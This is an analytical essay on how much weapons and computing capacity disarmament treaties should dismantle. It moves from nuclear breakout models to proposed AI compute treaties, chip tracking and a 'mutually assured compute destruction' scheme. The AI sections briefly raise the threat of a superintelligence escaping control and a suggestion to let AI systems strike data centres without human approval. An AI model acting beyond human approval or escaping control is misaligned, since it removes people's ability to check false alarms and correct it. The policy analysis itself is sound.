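The last premise is weakest when a state is desperate or the prize is very large. Craig illustrates the value of a nuclear monopoly with the late 1940s, when only the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union repeatedly had to back down. Sanctions might not deter a government that expected such a reward. But the American monopoly was less powerful than this suggests, since it did not prevent the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948. A state that cheats also takes its risks before it gets any reward,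 because others may catch it months or years before it has a weapon to protect itself. The argument depends only on cheating being a bad bet for most governments most of the time, and in that modest form it is persuasive.

### A simple model of warning

Let T be the time a state needs to rebuild, d the time before others detect it, and r the time they need to respond. Others are safe if:

T − d ≥ r

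Suppose rebuilding takes 18 months and rivals notice after 6. They then have 12 months to respond, which is enough for a response that takes 10 months but not for one that takes 15. If further dismantling raised the rebuilding time to 24 months, they would have 18 months, enough for either. Under the 1946 plan, other countries would have noticed almost immediately, because nobody can secretly seize a large international plant, so they would have had nearly the whole year to respond.

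The result depends heavily on the type of response. An air strike might take weeks to prepare, while sanctions might take years to work. If others can respond only by rebuilding at the same speed, r equals T, and the condition fails unless they detect the cheating immediately. If they detect it after 6 months, the cheat finishes 6 months ahead of them, whether rebuilding takes everyone one year or five.

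A cheat's lead can be much longer if its rival rebuilds more slowly. Suppose the cheat needs 12 months to rebuild and starts 6 months before its rival. It finishes 18 months ahead if the rival needs 24 months, but only 2 months ahead if the rival needs 8. A state that dismantles far more than its rival therefore takes a serious risk if it has no other way to respond. The consultants of 1946 wanted to spread the plants evenly for much the same reason.

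Detection is partly a matter of luck. If others have a 10 per cent chance of noticing in each month of rebuilding, the chance that they notice nothing is 28 per cent (0.9^12) over 12 months but only 2 per cent over 36 months. The table adds a case with better inspection, and assumes that others find out by the time the cheat finishes rebuilding.

| | T = 12 months, 10% a month | T = 36 months, 10% a month | T = 12 months, 20% a month |
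|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat finishes unseen | 28% | 2% | 7% |
| Others notice with at least 6 months left | 47% | 96% | 74% |
| Average lead if others can only rebuild at the same speed | 7.2 months | 9.8 months | 4.7 months |

Tripling the rebuilding time nearly guarantees that rivals have six months to act. But if their only response is to rebuild too, the cheating state's average lead grows slightly, because a slow programme that stays hidden gains a bigger head start. Doubling the monthly chance of detection shortens the lead in every case. Dismantlement is therefore most useful to governments that have a response other than building their own bombs, while better inspection helps whatever their response.

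The table optimistically assumes that every month brings a new chance of detection. If instead half of all secret programmes could never be detected and the other half ran a 20 per cent risk each month, the overall chance of detection in the first month would still be 10 per cent. But 53 per cent of programmes would remain undetected after 12 months and 50 per cent after 36, so the extra two years would raise the chance of detection by only about 3 percentage points.

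Negotiators should therefore start with the plants that are hardest to rebuild in secret, such as large reactors and plutonium separation facilities. To judge how much dismantling is enough, they also need to agree how they would respond to a breach and how long that would take. Once the time between detecting a breach and the end of rebuilding comfortably exceeds the slowest response they are counting on, further demolition adds little.

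### Keeping the factories as the deterrent

Some writers on disarmament think states should keep the ability to rebuild. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) traces the idea to the 1946 plan, in which each country's power to seize plants would deter the others from doing so. In 1960 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn suggested that the ability to expand arms production quickly might be especially valuable under arms control. In a 1984 book he argued that a country with this ability could sign agreements more safely because it could make cheating unprofitable.

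The journalist Jonathan Schell gave the idea its best-known form in *The Abolition* (1984). He wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without creating a world government to enforce the ban. Because nobody could erase the knowledge of how to build them, he proposed using it as the deterrent. A country that began to rearm would know that its rivals would do the same and cancel its advantage. He called this "weaponless deterrence", in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". His proposed treaty would let countries keep agreed preparations for making nuclear arms. An unimpressed reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* summed up the message as "agree to agree".

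Michael Mazarr, a defence analyst, proposed "virtual arsenals" in the 1990s, an arrangement much closer to storage than to dismantlement. Countries would keep warheads, missiles, guidance equipment and fissile material, but store some of the parts separately, so that they could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

Fetter describes a similar arrangement in which countries keep a small number of pits and other bomb parts in separate stores under international monitoring. Removing the parts would set off alarms, and the other countries would assemble their own weapons. In the model, T becomes very short but d falls almost to zero, so a country that cheated by using its declared parts would gain almost no lead. Fetter adds that countries would have less reason to hide bombs as insurance against cheating by others. The stores would have to survive a surprise attack, so he suggests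 several sites, deep burial or plans for rapid dispersal.

India and Pakistan once had something like virtual arsenals. In 1993 James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, said that both could assemble nuclear weapons within a very short time, and that this differed very little from having assembled ones. The two countries avoided war with each other until both tested weapons openly in 1998, then fought a limited war in 1999. One pair of rivals over a few years is thin evidence, but it shows that governments can treat unassembled weapons as real ones.

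The United States has used part of this reasoning to justify smaller warhead stocks. Ford, who spoke for the Bush administration on this in 2007, explains that officials hoped a modern production complex would let them keep fewer warheads in reserve. President Obama's 2010 review of nuclear policy made the same argument. But the United States is still struggling to restart pit production, so a plan that relies on factories to replace warheads has to include the cost of keeping them working.

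These proposals imply little dismantling beyond the finished weapons. Schell would have scrapped every warhead and kept enough capacity to make new ones, while Mazarr would have kept the warheads and taken them off their missiles. Both proposals need rivals to stay roughly equal, because a country whose factories had decayed could no longer deter anyone with them. Harald Müller, a German disarmament specialist, objects that such arrangements would preserve institutions with an interest in preventing full abolition and encourage people to think nuclear war could come at any time.

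### Schelling's nervous world

Schelling thought a disarmed world could be more dangerous than the present one. He had long argued that asking whether a country "has" the bomb is less useful than asking how many weapons it could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two. India, having already built some, might need only weeks. On this view, a disarmed world would still have nuclear powers, but they would need longer to produce a usable weapon.

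Schelling worried mainly that war would lead countries to rebuild nuclear weapons. None existed in 1939, but the United States invented and used them before the war ended. If a major war seemed likely, every responsible government would have to assume that its rivals were about to rebuild, and would try to build bombs first. The first to succeed could attack the other side's laboratories and plants or threaten to destroy its cities unless it surrendered. Schelling predicted a "nervous world" in which a dozen or more countries had "hair-trigger mobilization plans" with targets already chosen.

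Rivals may not be able to catch up as assumed, because a state that cheats and gains a three-month lead might bomb its rival's factories, and the rival might then never finish rebuilding. Another weakness of proposals to store weapons in parts is that an enemy could disable a weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the road between them, and monitoring would reveal where the warheads were.

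Schelling suggested that governments in a crisis might negotiate a "rearmament agreement", under which each side would build a small deterrent while inspectors watched, but he did not sound confident about the idea. He supported deep cuts in nuclear arsenals but doubted that having no weapons would be safer than having a few.

In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) replies that Schelling overestimated what a few nuclear weapons could do. He argues that they are good at destroying cities, but that wars end when armies face defeat. Countries that had agreed to disarm would, in his view, have accepted this and arranged a rapid conventional response to any breach. They would weigh the drawbacks of rearming and often decide against it.

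Bollfrass's reply is only partly convincing. Historians still disagree about how far the atomic bombs caused Japan to surrender, and a leader facing even two or three might not wait to find out. Bollfrass also assumes that Russia and the United States would be on good terms, since they would not otherwise have disarmed, but relations can sour later, as Schelling feared. Fetter has a similar view of where disarmament would have to start, but he describes a gradual process in which verified cuts improve relations and make further cuts possible. He argues that the 1987 missile treaty helped make START possible.

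Schelling's objection is strongest when rebuilding takes days or weeks. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, long enough for two countries with bomb parts in storage to race each other. If both had needed three years to rebuild, neither could have built a weapon before the crisis ended, and neither would have gained much by attacking the other's unfinished plants. Thorough dismantlement could therefore calm a short crisis, but not a war that lasted for years. Schelling asked whether minimising the capacity to rebuild would help, and said the answer would require working through many scenarios, which he had not seen anyone do.

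His own preference for keeping some weapons leads to a different answer about plants, because a country with a few hundred warheads on submarines that an enemy cannot find has little to fear from a rival's first few new bombs. Such a country can probably close spare factories at modest risk if it can still maintain its remaining warheads. Kahn would have disagreed, because he valued spare capacity as a way to punish cheating.

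Countries that give up every weapon face a harder choice about how much capacity to dismantle. If they rely on one another's factories for deterrence, they should keep roughly equal, well-protected capacity. If they rely on conventional forces or sanctions, they should dismantle much more, because those responses take time. But they cannot safely dismantle that much while they doubt they can detect cheating. Each would want to keep some capacity as insurance, and its rivals would notice and keep theirs. Inspection therefore has to improve before the most thorough dismantling, or at least alongside it.

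## AI data centres and chip factories

Governments that wanted to limit AI would also have to decide how much capacity to leave standing. No treaty yet restricts the computers on which companies build AI systems, but several research groups have proposed one. They fear that someone will build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, and lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. Most of their proposals would keep the computers because they also do a great deal of useful work.

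### Chips, buildings and factories

Companies train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. They then run the finished model for customers. Both jobs use AI chips, processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. Data centres house thousands of these chips, power and cool them, and connect them with fast links. Chip factories make the processors by printing and etching tiny circuits on silicon, and a few other firms make the special memory used with them.

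A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*), so most proposals concentrate on training.

Data centres are the quickest part to replace. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about 4 months. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt site, which draws roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would take 12 months. Finke considers a country outside a treaty that has already acquired the chips and is starting to build. The treaty's members would want to be free to resume their own work before that country finished, so he recommends letting a member leave on 4 months' notice.

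Chip factories would take much longer to rebuild. Barnett notes that new chip-making processes have taken decades to mature, although a country that could buy existing machines would need less time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might take "a decade or more" to build what it needed.

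If owners kept their chips, demolishing data centres would set them back by about a year at most. Destroying the chips too would add the time existing factories needed to replace them. The delay would be long only if the factories were dismantled as well. AI chips typically stay useful for only a few years, so closing the factories would gradually shrink the stock of useful chips even if nobody destroyed any. Closing a reactor does not shrink a stock of plutonium pits in this way, because plutonium lasts for thousands of years.

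### A treaty that leaves the machines running

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that AI developers are not on track to keep a superintelligence under control, and they have drafted a treaty to stop anyone building one. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, slightly fewer than some leading models took in August 2025. Runs of 10^22 to 10^24 calculations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

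Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be at a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands. Their owners could keep running existing models while inspectors, cameras and power meters monitored the sites for signs of training. If monitoring could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

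Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 chips because that many would take about a week to reach 10^22 calculations and two years to reach 10^24. By the same arithmetic, a site with 100,000 chips could pass the banned level of 10^24 in under three hours. A run of that size is not dangerous in itself, and a superintelligence would presumably take far more computation. But the treaty would depend very little on slow rebuilding and mainly on noticing a violation quickly and responding, at first with sanctions and as a last resort with sabotage, seizure or military strikes.

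They considered destroying the chips. This would lengthen the breakout time, the time a group would need to build a superintelligence once it started trying. A cheat would first have to set up chip production, which is slow and conspicuous. They decided that governments could track chips well enough that the extra time was not clearly worth the loss of every AI chip.

The draft is stricter about factories, because they could supply chips for many years. The United States and China could jointly cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, so that no country could build enough spare capacity for a quick breakout. Both would have to approve any sale of chip-making machines. Scher and colleagues particularly worry that a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave, so a country that withdrew would have to hand over or permanently disable its large groups of chips and its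 chip-making equipment.

This rule addresses a gap in the NPT, under which a departing state keeps its centrifuges. It would be hard to apply, because a government that left in order to build advanced AI would have strong reason to refuse to give up its equipment. The other parties would then have to take the equipment by force or let the government keep it.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the monitoring methods they examined needed years of research before they could be used. They wrote that physical access for inspectors could often make up for missing technology, if governments allowed it.

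### Plan A and mutual destruction

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a more permissive scheme in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scheme, describes a scenario that runs to 2040. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep training better models under a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

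Computing power keeps growing throughout Plan A. With more chips, companies can run large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning people cannot follow. But a government that broke the deal would have far more chips to race with than it had at the start.

The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" (compute means computing power). Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, describes the scheme. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other. If China detected American cheating, it would stop the messages and destroy the sites, and the United States could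 do the same if China cheated.

Each country would also keep some chips in "cold storage", safe from destruction. These reserves would be split in proportion to what countries had before the deal, with the United States holding 80 per cent, China 8 per cent and everyone else 12 per cent. If the deal broke down, the United States and China would in principle return to their original relative positions.

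The 1946 plan also relied on the location of plants, but it spread them so that each country could seize some on its own soil. Plan A puts each side's machines where its own army cannot protect them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient geography, though both are sovereign states with interests of their own. He adds that deliberate vulnerability does not necessarily bring stability. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that Plan A explains in detail how each side could destroy the other's computers but has no procedures for making decisions together.

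### What a broken deal would release

Forethought calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research and so produce better AI systems, faster and faster. By its reading of the plan, total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power makes such an explosion about five times faster.

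Two tenfold increases would make the explosion 5 × 5, or 25, times faster, and four would make it about 600 times faster. If it would have taken a year without the deal, it would take about two weeks after a breakdown in 2033 and a day or less after one in 2040. The 2040 estimate is much less reliable because it applies a rough rule across a ten-thousandfold increase. But even two weeks would leave other governments little time to act.

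Whether the extra speed matters depends on how dangerous the explosion would have been anyway. Forethought says that if it was 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a chip shortage would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the plan could create a new danger.

The threat of destruction is supposed to deter cheating. Forethought doubts that inspectors could detect cheating within days, or that a rival could destroy the sites before the cheat had copied its work elsewhere. Most of all, it doubts that the rival would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation, which deters attacks in a nuclear standoff, would here deter the attack meant to punish cheating, because a government that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own.

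The cold storage makes this worse for China. Under the plan, China would have 20 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States 35 per cent. If China answered American cheating by setting off the destruction, both would fall back on their reserves, and China's computing power would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. China would do this only if it believed that an uncontrolled AI was a greater danger than falling so far behind.

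Destroying the data centres would also not be enough, since a country that kept its chip factories could soon fill new data centres. The plan puts the factories, and the robots that could build more of them, in special zones within the rival's reach. By then these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to relax limits on chip exports, and expects the pressure against destroying an economy to be far greater. One fix it suggests is letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would prevent hesitation, but nobody could first check whether the alarm was false.

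Forethought would prefer to ban new chips and factories first and let AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could lift the ban later if they found that more hardware was safer. If they allowed growth first and then changed their minds, they would have to persuade people to destroy very expensive machines. Forethought admits that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that relying on software may make AI systems harder to understand. It is unsure which approach is safer overall, but it makes a good argument for starting with the ban because a ban is easier to reverse.

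### How growth shortens the time to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), written by an economist partly as a test for Plan A, models how long a pause could last if computing power kept growing. In the model, a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. It would take longer than six months because the follower at first gets about four-fifths of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas, and there are fewer left to pick up as the gap closes.

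Suppose the leader and the follower agree to pause for 36 months, and the follower considers cheating. The leader must discover any cheating and restart its own work before the follower catches up. The visible gap between them stays the same during the pause, but the number of chips doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner.

Gan gives each outcome a value. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and cheating without a response is worth 3.2. If p is the chance that the other side finds out in time and restarts the race, a country keeps its word when:

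2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

This holds when p is at least about 32 per cent. The less time there is, the more intensive the monitoring must be to reach that figure, and both countries have to pay for it. Neither would pay more than 1.5, its gain from the agreement compared with a race. With Gan's assumed cost of monitoring, both conditions can be met only if the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up.

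| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring | Better than a race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the agreement is no longer worthwhile. Plan A's pause would last five years.

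Gan chose the values, the risks and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, and says that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The dates change a great deal with the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to at least month 31.8, while doubling it rules out any agreement from the start. The date falls to month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart or computing power doubles every three months instead of six. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement works at the original monitoring cost.

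Some of the assumptions favour the agreement. In the model, a 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. Gan also treats overtaking the leader as decisive, which may overstate the reward for cheating, because in his example a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced level first.

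The direction of the effect is more believable than the date. In the earlier warning model, T gets shorter every month even though nobody has rebuilt anything. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing. This supports Forethought's preference for halting hardware first. The production cap that Scher and colleagues left optional would have much the same effect.

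### How far the older cases apply

AI's closest parallel with nuclear weapons is its supply chain. Like enrichment plants, chip factories are slow to build, difficult to run and hard to hide, and there are fewer of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. Three firms make the special memory they use, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could halt production if they had to, and that nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today. China's chip industry is growing, so this may not stay true.

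Closing chip factories would leave existing chips in place, just as closing enrichment plants leaves existing bomb uranium. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which outside researchers had traced 15.7 million to their owners. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find a site with about 10,000 H100s, but smaller sites may look like ordinary buildings.

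The AI Futures Project thinks that governments with access to sales records could trace 98.5 per cent of the 20.2 million existing chips. The other 1.5 per cent, if hidden, would be about 300,000 chips, several times what Barnett says a leading model needs. The project calculates that a secret programme with that many chips would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for hidden buildings, partly because improving methods may let many small sites train one model together.

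Data centres also resemble the factories that could switch from a legal coolant to CFCs in a week. The chips that run a permitted model can also train a forbidden one, without any rebuilding. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, fast enough to run today's models but not to train them. This is closer to disablement than to conversion, because an owner who got rid of the inspectors could put the fast cables back.

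The commercial stakes are much larger than they were for CFCs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, over three times what the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay to close China's entire CFC industry. Governments could not buy out AI computing on similar terms. AI companies also have no comparable substitute for chips, whereas CFC makers could sell replacements for CFCs. These differences probably explain why the drafters prefer monitoring to demolition.

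The comparison fails most seriously for software. A trained model is a file, and Barnett puts the weights of the largest openly published models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy. A hidden germ sample raises a similar problem, but a skilled microbiologist has to grow it, and a copied model needs no such step. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would also have to watch the groups of chips that can run it, which are much smaller than those needed to train it.

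The amount of computing capacity that counts as dangerous also keeps falling, whereas the plutonium needed for a given kind of nuclear bomb has stayed about the same for decades. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed to train a model of given ability by two-thirds every year. If that went on for five years, 16 chips could train a model that takes nearly 4,000 today, and the limit in the draft treaty would no longer be safe. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. Barnett, who helped write it, rates the spread of chips as difficult to reverse, but advances in training methods and the creation of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse. Dismantling data centres would therefore add much more time if governments did it before anyone had trained a dangerous model than if they did it afterwards.
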